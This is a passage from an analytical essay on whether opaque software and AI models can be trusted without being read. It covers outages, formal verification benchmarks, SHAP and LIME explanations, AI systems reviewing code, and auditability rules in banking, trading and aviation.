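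Hard-to-read code may have contributed to the outage, since reviewers missed the defect and the interaction was hard to foresee. But the defect appeared only under heavy load, and a test at that load could have revealed it however readable the code was. Some of the outage must also have been spent restarting servers and restoring traffic, which more readable code would not have sped up.

Woodruff treats Microsoft's outage as a failure of human-written code, and concedes that nobody can point to an outage caused by AI-written code. Microsoft said that AI agents had nothing to do with the outage, but that does not necessarily establish whether a person or an AI wrote the July fix. Breck-McKye (2026) points out in *Software is breaking down at a systemic level* that companies like Microsoft don't disclose whether AI helped build the systems that fail.

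An earlier AWS outage, in October 2025, took many customers, including ChatGPT, offline for 15 hours. *AI code quality* (Hall, 2026) describes the published cause as a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on which of two processes finishes first. The fault erased the internet address of a database service that much of AWS relied on. The software was automated but, according to the published account, the fault did not come from AI-written code. Race conditions are hard to find by reading code because each process can look correct by itself.

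### Accidents that nobody can count

Surveys suggest that AI-related outages are far more common than these few cases. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) cites a report in which four in five organisations had had outages caused by AI code. This could be true, since many outages are too small to become news. But an organisation that has had one minor outage counts the same as one that has had fifty, and AI-written code can be faulty even when it is easy to read.

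Accident reports also leave out the failures that legibility prevents. If a technician at Knight had compared the eight servers on July 31, the firm would have kept $460 million and the SEC would have had nothing to investigate. Failures that nobody can explain are missing too, or are reported only vaguely. If a trading model gradually loses money because a pattern has vanished, its owners may never call the loss an accident. Both gaps make illegibility look less harmful than it is. But journalists have good reason to pursue any outage that might involve AI, so the publicised cases may exaggerate AI's role.

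The number of accidents means little without the number of systems in use. Suppose that 80 of 100 outages involve readable systems. Readable systems might seem more dangerous, but if they make up 95 per cent of all systems, the unreadable ones fail

(20/5) / (80/95) = 4.75

times as often. Nobody has published such a comparison for systems that do the same job.

Woodruff cites a tracker that lists 63 major outages at four large internet infrastructure companies since 2020, 19 of them in 2026. The previous six years averaged about seven a year, so outages have become much more frequent unless the tracker missed more of the early ones. Most of the outages began with a change to the software or its settings. The increase could come from more changes, less careful review, code that is harder to read, or the rush to patch old flaws. Separating these explanations would require the companies to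 publish how many changes they made, who or what wrote each one, and whether anyone read it.

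## Tests of substitutes for reading

People can have reasons to trust an artifact they haven't read. A computer may have proved that the artifact does what they asked, a separate method may explain its output, or another AI system may have reviewed it. Readers use legibility for more than finding errors, so a substitute can find errors well without serving their other purposes.

### Proving that a program sorts

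Formal verification is proof by computer that a program meets a precisely written specification. For a program that sorts a list of numbers, an obvious specification is that the output is in order:

for all positions i < j: output[i] ≤ output[j]

A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, because an empty list has no two items out of order. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. Even that wording is too loose, since a program could turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3. Counting solves the problem:

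for every value v: count(v, output) = count(v, input)

With both conditions in place, a proof can be short. Insertion sort sets aside the first item, x, sorts the rest in the same way, and puts x back just before the first item that is at least as large, or at the end if there is none. An empty list is already sorted. If the program correctly sorts every list of n items, then given a list of n + 1, it sets x aside and sorts the other n correctly. After it puts x back, everything before x is smaller and everything after x is at least as large, so the list is in order. The program removed only x and put it back, so the counts match too. It therefore works on lists of every length, which no number of tests could establish.

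Verification tools differ in how much of a proof they automate. With Dafny, a language designed for verification, or Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs, the programmer supplies hints and an automatic solver tries to complete the proof. In Lean, a person or an AI system usually has to supply much more of the proof, which Lean's kernel then checks.

The proof covers only the properties in the specification. The sorting specification doesn't limit running time, and insertion sort is slow on long lists. If the program sorted customer records by date, a similar specification would let two records with the same date swap places, which might matter to whoever reads the result.

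A proof can replace reading the code for someone looking for errors, as long as the specification is right. It also makes changes safer, because the tool can check the new version. But *SDAD* (2026), a proposal for building software from specifications, warns that a formally correct program may still be opaque to a new employee or to an engineer who has to repair it in an emergency. The two conditions above define sorting, but someone who reads only them won't learn how to do it.

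### How often AI can supply the proof

Success rates depend heavily on what the AI has to write. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) gave nine models formal specifications and required code with a proof. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer models on 1,006 programming-competition problems, and in the hardest version the model also had to write the specification. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) used 43 whole repositories instead of single functions. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) supplied both the code and the specification, and required only a proof that the code met the specification or that it didn't.

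| Test | What the AI had to write | Best single system |
|---|---|---|
| Bursuc and colleagues, September 2025 | Code and proof | 67.5% in Dafny, 30.9% in Verus, 17.9% in Lean |
| Xie and colleagues, May 2026 | Proof, in one attempt | 13.8% in Verus |
| Xie and colleagues, May 2026 | Specification, code and proof, in one attempt | 6.8% in Verus |
| Ye and colleagues, August 2026 | Code and proof for a whole repository | 27 of 43 in Lean |
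| Ganguly and colleagues, October 2026 | Proof or disproof, on 189 older tasks | 100% in Lean |
| Ganguly and colleagues, October 2026 | Proof, on 2,000 harder statements | 52.7% in Lean |

The rates don't form a single trend because the tasks differ. The 2025 benchmark's better-known figures (82 per cent in Dafny, 44 in Verus and 27 in Lean) count a task as solved if any of the nine models solved it.

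Progress is clearest on the 189 older tasks, which come from a benchmark called VERINA. When VERINA was introduced in 2025, the best model tested proved 4.9 per cent of the tasks in one attempt. Later that year Harmonic's system, Aristotle, proved or disproved 183 of the 189. Ganguly and colleagues' system, built on Anthropic's Fable 5, proved or disproved all of them. It had far more help than the models in the first test, since it could send parts of a proof to other copies of the model, and its hardest proofs used more than 300 copies. More rounds of repairs also helped in the May test, where the best model's success rate on proofs for a sample of 200 problems rose from 14.5 per cent after one round to 48.5 per cent after ten.

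The harder statements were about Rust programs that software had translated into Lean. The proofs had to cover details a mathematician would ignore, such as whether a sum still fits in 32 bits. The system proved 84 per cent of statements about edge cases but only 31 per cent of explicit contracts, which specify what a function requires and guarantees.

### Specifications that leave something out

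Some developers conclude that people can stop reading code if they read specifications instead. *Code Will Become Opaque*, by Scidonia, which sells a verification tool, argues that code can become as opaque as machine code as long as the contracts are clear and a prover has checked them. Its example is a function that transfers money between two accounts. The contract requires the sender to have enough money, and guarantees that the transfer won't make the sender's balance negative or change the total of the two balances.

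The contract is easy to read, but its guarantees don't specify the amount. A function that moved no money would satisfy it, as would one that moved the sender's entire balance. The article also includes the question of whether a sorting function always returns a list in order, a condition that an empty list satisfies.

AI-written specifications often have such gaps. In *VerusEval*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied 13,716 attempts by language models to write Verus contracts with proofs. The verifier accepted one contract for a function that returns the shortest list in a collection, even though the contract did not require the result to come from the collection. It required the result to have the right length, so for the collection [1, 2] and [3] it allowed the answer [9].

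Only 42.3 per cent of the accepted attempts also passed three checks of the contract's meaning: a search for empty conditions, a test on concrete examples and a comparison with a reference contract. The other 57.7 per cent are not all wrong, because a failed comparison may mean only that the solver couldn't find a proof. The reference contracts were also unreliable; reviewers examined 61 suspicious ones and judged 36 probably defective. The 23.6 per cent that failed on concrete examples are stronger evidence of error, though those examples also relied on the reference contracts.

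People have trouble spotting mistakes in specifications. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, gave 86 Python programmers short functions, each with a one-line condition that its output was supposed to meet. The programmers correctly judged 74 per cent of the right conditions but only 49 per cent of the wrong ones, and were about equally confident about both. One function returned the items that two lists have in common, without repeats. The wrong condition kept repeats, so for the lists 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4 it required 1, 1 when the correct answer was 1. Explanations in English didn't improve the programmers' judgement overall, and poor explanations made them more confident. The conditions were much shorter than the specification of a real product.

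Longer specifications can take almost as much reading as the code. In Xie and colleagues' benchmark, the median specification had 26 lines and the median program 33. Human experts had reviewed the specifications, but further checks, mostly automated tests, found 60 that allowed wrong answers. Competition problems may be an unfavorable test of specifications because the programs are so short. The two sorting conditions stay the same however complicated the sorting method becomes, so a specification saves the most reading when a complicated method produces a result that is simple to describe.

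*Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) treats a 926-word plain English specification as the permanent record of a program, and recommends staying under 1,500 words, or 15 minutes of reading. Plain English is easier to read than a formal language but more ambiguous. The paper suggests having two engineers or two models build the program independently, since any difference in behaviour reveals a gap in the specification. This would not reveal a gap that both filled in the same wrong way.

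It is also unclear whether people will read specifications once AI writes those too. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) examined student projects in which AI agents wrote the code from specifications. Agents also wrote the specifications in most of the projects, and only 12 per cent of the specifications changed after coding began.

### A SHAP calculation with two inputs

Trading and credit models rarely have a specification they can be proved to meet, so firms use post-hoc explanations. One method, SHAP, uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. SHAP starts from the model's average output, reveals the inputs one at a time and credits each with the change that follows. The credit each input gets depends on the order, so SHAP averages over every order.

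Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example in which this misleads. Put in terms of loans, an applicant with a job always scores 1. Without a job, a homeowner scores 1.5 and anyone else −0.5. If the four kinds of applicant are equally common, the average score is 0.75, and the average among homeowners is 1.25. For an applicant who has both a job and a home, the calculation is:

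| Order of revealing | Credit to the job | Credit to the home |
|---|---|---|
| Job first | 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Home first | 1 − 1.25 = −0.25 | 1.25 − 0.75 = 0.5 |
| Average (SHAP value) | 0 | 0.25 |

The two values add up to 0.25, the difference between this applicant's score and the average. But the applicant would still have scored 1 without the home, while losing the job would have changed the score. A lender who cited the input with the largest SHAP value as the reason for the score would be wrong.

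SHAP followed its formula correctly, and the error is in reading the result as an account of what determined this score. Létoffé and colleagues chose the example to expose the flaw, so it doesn't show how often real models behave this way. They also propose a corrected method.

### Testing SHAP and LIME on real models

One way to test an explanation is to change something inside the model and see whether the output responds as predicted. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested SHAP this way on 116 internal features of a language model. SHAP's ranking of the features by importance had a correlation of only 0.26 to 0.28 with their measured effects, and SHAP did not reliably predict whether a feature would push the output up or down. The plain weights of a linear model predicted direction better, with a correlation of 0.41. SHAP might do better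 on credit models, because inputs such as a borrower's income are very different from features inside a language model.

LIME, the other common method, makes small changes to a case, records the model's outputs, and fits a simple formula to them. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), the typical formula accounted for about 55 per cent of the variation in the model's outputs for similar cases, and one formula in five accounted for less than half. SHAP's values added up to the model's output almost perfectly in the same tests, but the method guarantees that sum, so the match is not evidence that the individual values are right.

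Studies disagree about whether LIME or SHAP is more stable. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) found LIME less stable on business and credit data. But *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* found that grouping numerical inputs into coarse ranges changed LIME's values less than SHAP's, so the ranking evidently depends on what the test changes. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) found both methods much less robust than DeepLIFT, which works through a neural network's layers, and therefore left them out of its combined explanations. In *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, Lin and Wang (2025) repeatedly trained a model to predict credit-card defaults and found that the consistency of a variable's SHAP values depended on how important the variable was. An explanation can also be stable but consistently wrong, as LIME's poor fit suggests.

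LIME and SHAP often agree on which inputs matter but not on their order. In the credit-risk study *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), eight inputs appeared in both methods' top ten, but the top input under LIME, whether the borrower owned a home, ranked eleventh under SHAP. A bank that gave rejected applicants only the main reason could therefore change that reason by switching methods.

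Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had run into conflicting explanations. In a separate survey, 86 per cent of responses described either an arbitrary way of choosing between them, such as using a favourite method, or no way at all. Wilson (2025), in *Explainable AI in Finance*, warns that providers may pick whichever method hides a bias or satisfies a regulator. The survey is evidence of careless rather than deliberate choices, but the freedom to choose between explanations makes both possible.

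Post-hoc explanations can help the people who build a model. If both methods rank a customer's record number among the top inputs, something is probably wrong with the data, and an engineer can check. Such explanations are much less suitable for assigning responsibility or for learning a method to use elsewhere, because people usually act on them in those cases without checking.

### One AI system reviewing another

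An AI reviewer needs no specification, can look for any kind of fault and can suggest a repair. If it catches enough faults, it could replace more of what human readers do than a proof can.

*Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (Ye, Ghai and colleagues, 2026) cites T-LLM, a tool that checks whether a rewritten program still behaves like the original. T-LLM combines a conventional checker with a language model as judge. Its false-acceptance rate is 33.8 per cent, which on the usual definition means that it accepted about one in three faulty rewrites. Checking that behaviour is unchanged is a narrower job than ordinary code review, and the rate does not measure how often the tool rejected correct rewrites.

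In Bursuc and colleagues' benchmark, a language model compared the translated specifications with their originals to catch lost requirements. People later inspected a sample of tasks that models had solved and found that roughly 9 per cent of the specifications were too weak and another 15 per cent were poor translations. Some of the weak specifications came from the original sources, so not every fault was an error by the model that checked the translations.

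Human review is an imperfect alternative. The programmers in Kaufman and Murali's study failed to recognise about half of the wrong conditions, though the tasks are too different for a direct comparison with T-LLM.

Adding reviewers helps only if they miss different things. If each of two reviewers misses a share m of faults, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

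m² + ρm(1 − m)

If each reviewer misses 33.8 per cent of faults, two reviewers whose misses are independent would together miss about 11 per cent. They would miss about 23 per cent if the correlation between their misses were 0.5, and the full 33.8 per cent if they missed exactly the same faults.

Models tend to fail on the same tasks. Multiplying the Dafny failure rates of the nine models in the 2025 benchmark gives a chance of about one in 1,600 that all nine would fail a task if their failures were independent. All nine failed on nearly 18 per cent of the tasks. Much of this must be because some tasks are harder than others, or even impossible, and the models were writing proofs rather than reviewing code. The result is still a reason not to assume independence, as is OpenAI's experiment with provers and verifiers, in which a verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool.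 Planting known faults in code and recording which reviewers miss each one would measure more directly how often they miss the same faults.

### Safer artifacts and easier approval

Good substitutes for reading can speed up the loss of legibility, which isn't always bad. In the illustrative model of the firm, the firm gains 2.5 a year by switching to the unreadable artifact, while society loses 1.5. If formal verification halves the chance of failure, to 0.5 per cent a year, at no extra cost, the firm's gain rises to 2.75. This gives the firm more reason to switch, but society now gains 0.75 a year instead of losing 1.5.

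A post-hoc explanation might have the opposite effect. If an auditor waived the audit charge for any model that came with a SHAP report, and the report cost 0.1 a year, the firm would switch and gain 2.4. The chance of failure would be the same as before, so society would lose 1.6.

Some kinds of verification also keep a readable version in use. Ye, Ghai and colleagues had AI agents speed up simple programs and prove in Lean that each new version always gives the same result as the original. The agents did this for 156 of the 189 VERINA programs. One original program tried every combination to find the longest rising sequence in a list, and its replacement stored earlier results in a table. The simple program serves as the specification, so nobody has to write one separately, and engineers can read it while customers run the faster version. Equivalence checking does the same job for chips.

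The median speed-up was only about 12 per cent. The agents also sped up 92 functions in 17 applications that an AI system had translated into Lean from languages such as C and Rust, but only 15 of these functions ran faster than the originals. A firm that needs speed might therefore prefer an unproved C program.

The difficulty of proving code correct can favour readable code. In *Vero*, the agents sometimes replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler and slower one that was easier to verify. *Vero* reports only five such cases among 172 pairings of an agent with a repository, but in those five the agents proved all 250 specifications, compared with 201 when they had to use the original algorithm. This pressure towards simplicity will probably weaken as AI gets better at proofs, because agents will then be able to verify the faster, more complicated algorithm.

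## Auditability rules and what followed them

A firm may adopt an unreadable artifact without any other way to check it, especially if outsiders bear most of the risk. Regulators have responded with four types of rule. The table shows how each applies to the trading firm from the opening example, whose neural network turns market data into orders.

| Type of rule | What the firm must do | What the rule protects |
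|---|---|---|
| Legibility rule | Use a model that a competent outsider can follow | Legibility |
| Charge on opacity | Do extra paperwork or hold extra capital if it keeps the network | Legibility, if the charge exceeds the network's advantage |
| Record rule | Store the inputs, model versions and orders so that an examiner can replay them | Auditability |
| Output limit | Block orders above a set size, whatever the model's reasons | Other people's money |

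Many laws combine several types of rule. Record rules and output limits don't keep readable artifacts in use, and may speed up their replacement by making unreadable ones easier to defend.

### Limits and records in trading

The US market access rule removed a competitive advantage, though the advantage was speed rather than opacity. A broker can let clients send orders to an exchange under the broker's name. Checking those orders takes time, so some fast traders preferred brokers who didn't check. The research firm Aite Group estimated in 2009 that unchecked orders made up 38 per cent of trading in US shares. In 2010 the SEC banned unchecked orders, and brokers now have to apply automatic limits before an order reaches the exchange. Every broker had to impose the delay, so traders could accept it without falling behind their rivals.

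Knight Capital broke this rule in 2012, and the SEC fined it $12 million, less than 3 per cent of what it had lost in the accident. The risk of such a loss hadn't made the firm careful, so the threat of a bigger fine might not have helped.

The EU's rules for algorithmic traders, known as RTS 6, have applied since January 2018. Firms must test their algorithms, cap the price and size of orders, and be able to cancel every outstanding order at once. They must also assess and validate their systems every year, and their monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. On legibility, RTS 6 requires only that compliance staff have at least a general understanding of how the algorithms operate. A firm using a neural network could probably meet this requirement by explaining how engineers trained the network and what limits surround it. The industry, too, prefers output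 limits and records.

In 2012, after the flash crash, the SEC ordered the exchanges to build a single database of orders in US shares and options. The exchanges took about twelve years and spent hundreds of millions of dollars to do so. Investigators can now reconstruct a day's trading much faster, but the database doesn't record why traders placed their orders.

### American bank guidance in 2011 and 2026

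In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued SR 11-7, which was the main American guidance on banks' models for the next fifteen years. It came closer than the trading rules to requiring models to be legible. On April 17, 2026, the agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
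|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with the model to understand how it operates | "Adequate", for purposes such as continuity and tracking repairs |
| Checking the design | Examine the theory and assumptions behind it | Examine the theory, or use interpretability measures or comparison with other models where more practical |
| Regular review | At least once a year | As often as the model's purpose and changes warrant |
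| Models covered | Quantitative methods in general | Complex quantitative methods, but no generative or agentic AI |
| Banks covered | Banks of all sizes in principle | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |

The documentation standard is the most important loss for legibility. The old wording let an examiner test whether a newcomer could work out how the model operated. Showing that documentation is not "adequate" would be much harder.

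The new practice of checking a model against a second one has some merit. No theory explains why a neural network has the weights it has, so a bank required to provide one might invent it. Comparing two models is more honest, and if the second is readable, the bank also learns how much accuracy it gains from the opaque one. But if both are opaque, their agreement may mean only that they make the same mistakes.

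SR 26-2 also attracted attention for its statement that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". This is a smaller change than it seems, because the agencies had already adopted rules in 2021 under which examiners don't criticise a bank merely for departing from guidance. A footnote in SR 26-2 refers to those rules and preserves the agencies' power to act against unsafe practices that result from poor management of models.

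The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, which creates an odd incentive. It covers a regression that helps to price loans but would not cover an AI agent that did the same job, so a bank that takes the guidance seriously would face more explicit expectations for the more readable tool. The Federal Reserve says the guidance excludes these systems because they are novel and changing rapidly, and it tells banks to decide on suitable controls themselves. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that the agencies planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including the excluded kinds, so the gap may be temporary.

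Competition may have contributed to the change. The agencies write that technology and increased competition have driven banks towards innovative methods, and they cite industry feedback among their reasons for revising the text. But they also cite their own supervisory experience, and they would have written much the same document if they had simply wanted to regulate less. Less than eight months have passed, too little time to tell whether banks have moved to less readable models.

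### Permission to be less explainable

Seven months before SR 26-2, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and two colleagues at the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, proposed a more demanding compromise in *Managing explanations* (2025). They reviewed six sets of guidelines from five countries and found that most never mention explainability but implicitly require it through their rules on documentation, validation and boards of directors. A strict reading of these rules could exclude deep neural networks, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think a ban would stop banks from using some models that manage risk better.

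They would let a bank use a model that falls somewhat short of the standard if it performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones. In return, the bank would have to test the model's stability often, monitor its outputs and be ready to stop using it quickly. Automatic circuit breakers could halt the model in extreme conditions.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest tightening an existing limit on the output of models that determine how much capital a bank must hold. Under the international Basel III rules, a bank's own models can't reduce its total risk-weighted assets, the figure on which its capital requirement depends, below 72.5 per cent of what the standard method gives. If the standard method gives 100 and a neural network gives 60, the bank has to use 72.5. With a hypothetical floor of 85, the largest reduction the bank could get from any model would fall from 27.5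 to 15. The floor protects depositors from a model that underestimates risk and reduces the benefit of using an opaque one, without requiring anyone to understand the model.

The proposal that developers justify a complex model against a simpler one is especially useful because it would give a bank a reason to look for readable alternatives, like the one-line rule that matched the stock-market model with 12,000 features. However, the bank would choose the simpler model for the comparison, and could choose a weak one.

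### Reasons for refusing a loan

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, the reasons must be specific and must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. The official commentary allows lenders that use scoring systems to simply name the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below average.

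If a refused applicant gets 20 points for credit history and 35 for income, and the averages are 50 and 40, the shortfalls are 30 and 5, so credit history is the main reason for the refusal. This works because a traditional scorecard gives each factor its own points. In a neural network, the effect of income can depend on credit history and all the other inputs, so neither factor has a fixed shortfall. The lender then needs a post-hoc method to explain the refusal, and two such methods can produce different main reasons.

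In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces the law against many lenders, stated that a model's complexity doesn't excuse a lender from giving accurate reasons. The duty comes from the Act and the regulation, so it doesn't depend on that statement. It puts opaque models at a disadvantage, which may help explain why banks have been slower to use self-learning models in lending than in detecting fraud. But lenders can satisfy the law with an accurate list of factors, without explaining how or why each one counted against the applicant, so the model itself can remain unreadable.

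The EU's AI Act goes further on paper, treating systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk unless they are used to detect fraud. Providers of these systems must keep technical documentation, build in automatic logging and give users enough information to interpret the output. People significantly affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it. The Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include share trading, mathematical proof, chip design or most ordinary software.

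The Act as adopted in 2024 set these duties to start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Lenders therefore cannot rely on the 2024 text alone to know when they must comply. Separate documentation duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that a code of practice now includes a standard form for this information, which makes it somewhat easier for banks to learn about models they buy. The form describes the model and how its developer built it, but does not make its weights easier to understand.

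### India's black-box rule

India's securities regulator, SEBI, put a heavier burden on opaque trading algorithms than on transparent ones in the same market, so its rule is the closest thing to a natural experiment on whether the added burden works. SEBI's circular *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (February 4, 2025) covers algorithms that ordinary investors use through their brokers. It calls an algorithm a white box if users can see and understand its logic and could replicate it, and a black box if they can't.

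Every order from either kind of algorithm carries an identifier from the exchange, which creates an audit trail. The exchange tests each algorithm and keeps a kill switch that can stop all orders from it. Black-box providers must also register as research analysts, a licensed profession, and maintain a detailed research report on each algorithm. If they change the logic, they have to register the result as a new algorithm and write a new report.

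*Explaining the latest SEBI algo trading regulations*, by the large Indian broker Zerodha, describes the difference in practice. A provider registers a white-box algorithm once and can then offer it to any trader. Black-box providers take on all the compliance work that comes with an analyst's licence. *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2025), from the National Stock Exchange of India (NSE), states that one provider also can't host the black boxes of several outside analysts. An analyst with a single opaque strategy therefore has to become an algorithm provider too.

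The burden could be very high for machine learning. If retraining counts as a change in logic, a model retrained every night would need about 250 registrations and reports a year. The circular leaves unclear whether retraining counts, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues found the same uncertainty about what constitutes a change in banks' AI models.

SEBI postponed the start twice. It had planned to begin on August 1, 2025, but the exchanges issued their detailed instructions only on July 22. Brokers and vendors asked for more time, and SEBI moved the date to October 1. On September 30, it gave brokers who still weren't ready a series of deadlines, because most had said they needed longer to change their systems (SEBI, 2025). Those who missed the deadlines could not take on new retail clients for this kind of trading from January 5, 2026. The whole framework has applied to all brokers since April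 1, 2026, eight months late, as QuantInsti's *Algorithmic Trading in India (2026)* confirms. SEBI gave firms more time to comply but kept the distinction between the two kinds of algorithm.

In a sample of thirteen NSE notices from November 2025 to July 2026, each approving one company, ten companies offered only white-box algorithms. They include Neutrino Trading, in *Algo Provider* (2025), and Futures Unchained, in a July 2026 notice. Modern Algos and Stockwiz offered both white-box and black-box algorithms, according to notices from January and March 2026. Stratzy, which NSE approved in December 2025, offered only black-box algorithms.

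One would expect this if the charge worked, but it is weak evidence that it did. Nobody has published a comparable count from before the rule, when most providers may already have sold simple strategies. The notices also don't show how much money follows each kind of algorithm. In addition, SEBI's definition depends on what users can see. A one-line rule that the provider keeps secret is a black box, so a provider could escape the charge by publishing the rule. That would benefit investors, but it wouldn't show that the charge can displace models that even their makers can't read.

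The lighter rules for investors who program their own algorithms have already raised some concern about evasion. These investors need to register an algorithm only if it sends orders above a set rate. According to Business Standard's *Street signs* (2026), the exchange warned brokers in November against classifying ordinary investors as these "tech-savvy" clients. Brokers must obtain an undertaking from each tech-savvy client, who also gives up access to the exchange's complaints procedure for losses caused by the algorithm's logic. Brokers that fail to obtain the undertaking face a penalty of ₹5,000 per client, up to ₹1 lakh (₹100,000, or roughly $1,000).

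The penalty reaches its maximum at 20 clients, so further missing undertakings add nothing to it. For 1,000 clients, it comes to ₹100 each. The warning doesn't show how many brokers have misclassified clients, but a fine this small would hardly deter a broker that profited from doing so. Vora and Shah (2026), in *The Rise of Algorithmic Trading In Securities Market*, call India's rules stricter than America's because exchanges must approve algorithms in advance. This approval may well matter more than the fines, since a broker can't offer an algorithm without it. SEBI is now preparing guidelines on AI in capital markets, according to Business Today's *SEBI's AI rules* (2026).

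### Traceability in aircraft software

Aviation has had strict rules for software longer than any other field. The DO-178C standard, published in December 2011, continues a series that began in the early 1980s. The number of objectives that software must meet depends on how much harm its failure could do. There are 71 if a failure could destroy an aircraft and 26 if it would have only minor effects.

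The central rule is traceability. Engineers break each aircraft requirement into software requirements, link these to the code, and link the code to tests. They must be able to follow the links in both directions. If code has no matching requirement, they have to remove it or show that it can't run by accident. Knight Capital's disused Power Peg code would have failed this check.

The most critical software also has to pass a demanding kind of testing, in which every condition in a decision must be shown to affect the outcome by itself. Take the decision "A and (B or C)". There are eight combinations of true and false, but four are enough:

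| A | B | C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | False | True |
| False | True | False | False |
| True | False | False | False |
| True | False | True | True |

The first two rows differ only in A, the first and third only in B, and the last two only in C. The result changes in each pair. A decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 tests, so programmers have a reason to keep decisions simple.

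Certification consultants' estimates of the extra cost range from about 20 per cent of development cost to well over 100 per cent. The consultants sell help with compliance, but even the low figure would be a serious disadvantage in most software markets. Aircraft makers pay it because neither they nor their competitors can sell an airliner without a certificate. Regulators accept other ways of showing that software is safe, but a manufacturer would have to persuade them that its alternative was as good.

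Neural networks fit the standard badly. Engineers can trace the code that runs a network to a requirement, but they can't trace any single weight to one. A network also repeats the same few arithmetic operations for every input, so a handful of tests can exercise all its code but show almost nothing about whether the weights are right.

An experimental collision-avoidance system for drones shows the drawbacks this can have. Its designers had stored the best manoeuvre for each situation in a table of about two gigabytes, which was too large for much aircraft hardware. Researchers compressed the table into neural networks of a few megabytes, and in 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues used an automatic solver to prove several safety properties of these networks. The proofs give real assurance, but only about the properties they cover. The European regulator EASA has proposed a separate process for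 machine learning, which traces requirements to the training data and the trained model. An industry committee formed in 2019 has been drafting a dedicated standard. DO-178C itself offers no established way to certify a network for the most critical functions, so in practice it acts as a legibility rule for those functions.

Aircraft software has a very good record. The computer scientist John Rushby observed in 2011 that its problems had come from mistaken requirements, which the code had correctly followed. Complete records from requirement to test are of little use if nobody with enough knowledge questions the requirement. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, fit the pattern Rushby described. The flight-control software pushed the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor, as its design allowed. Boeing employees had done much of the certification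 work for the regulator, and an international review found that the regulator's own staff knew too little about the function.

### When a rule can outweigh the market

These cases suggest five conditions for a rule to remain effective when breaking it gives firms a competitive advantage. The rule has to cover nearly all competitors, set a standard that inspectors can check, and carry penalties that outweigh the gain from breaking it. The inspectors need enough skill to apply the standard. Firms must also be unable to avoid the rule by moving the work abroad or renaming it.

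| Rule | Ways around it | What an inspector can check | Cost of breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | Very few | Links between requirements, code and tests | No certificate, so no sales |
| US market access rule | Few for anyone trading on American exchanges | Whether the limits block a forbidden order | Fines, such as Knight's $12 million |
| US duty to give reasons for refusing credit | Few for anyone lending to Americans | Whether a reason is specific, and with more difficulty whether it is true | Damages, with the punitive part capped at $500,000 or less in class actions |
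| India's black-box rule | Reclassifying clients | Whether a licence and a report exist | No access to the market without approval, but small fines for missing undertakings |
| SR 26-2 | Generative AI, or lending by firms that aren't banks | Very little, since it sets no enforceable standard | Nothing for non-compliance alone |

Penalty and skill are closely connected. In the illustrative model, the firm gains 2.5 a year by switching to the unreadable artifact. If inspectors detect a violation with probability q in a given year and impose a fine F, the rule deters the firm only if

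qF > 2.5

If inspectors detect one violation in ten, the fine must exceed 25, a quarter of the firm's capital. If they detect one in fifty, it must exceed 125, which is more than the firm has. Even an unlimited fine can't make up for inspectors who hardly ever recognise a violation. Withholding permission to sell works better because the firm has to prove its case before it earns anything, but inspectors still need to recognise a bad case. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that training supervisors to assess explanations of AI models is "no trivial task", and that even inherently readable models can be hard to understand.

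A rule also works better across borders if it applies where people use an artifact rather than where engineers make it. An airliner needs approval in the country that registers it, and an American lender must give borrowers reasons for its decisions wherever its programmers work. The AI Act similarly covers foreign providers whose systems' output is used in the EU. A rule about how engineers write code would be far easier to escape, because they can write it anywhere and sell only the result.

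Legibility is the hardest of the four demands to check. An inspector can test an output limit by sending an order that is too large, and can test a record by replaying it. Whether a competent person could follow a model in reasonable time depends on who that person is and how much time counts as reasonable. Regulators could measure legibility by giving an independent engineer a fixed number of hours with an artifact and then asking the engineer to predict its behaviour. None of the rules in the table requires such a test.

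### The case against such rules

A legibility rule can harm customers if the readable model is worse. Even the small difference in accuracy on FICO's credit data would mean some extra loans to people who couldn't repay and some extra refusals of people who could. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues similarly argue that clients of insurers and banks may benefit from better risk management even when nobody can fully explain the models behind it. They also cite the Canadian banking supervisor and the Global Risk Institute, which say that complex models don't always predict better. Both claims can be right about different data, which is a reason to require a comparison of the models before banning the less readable ones.

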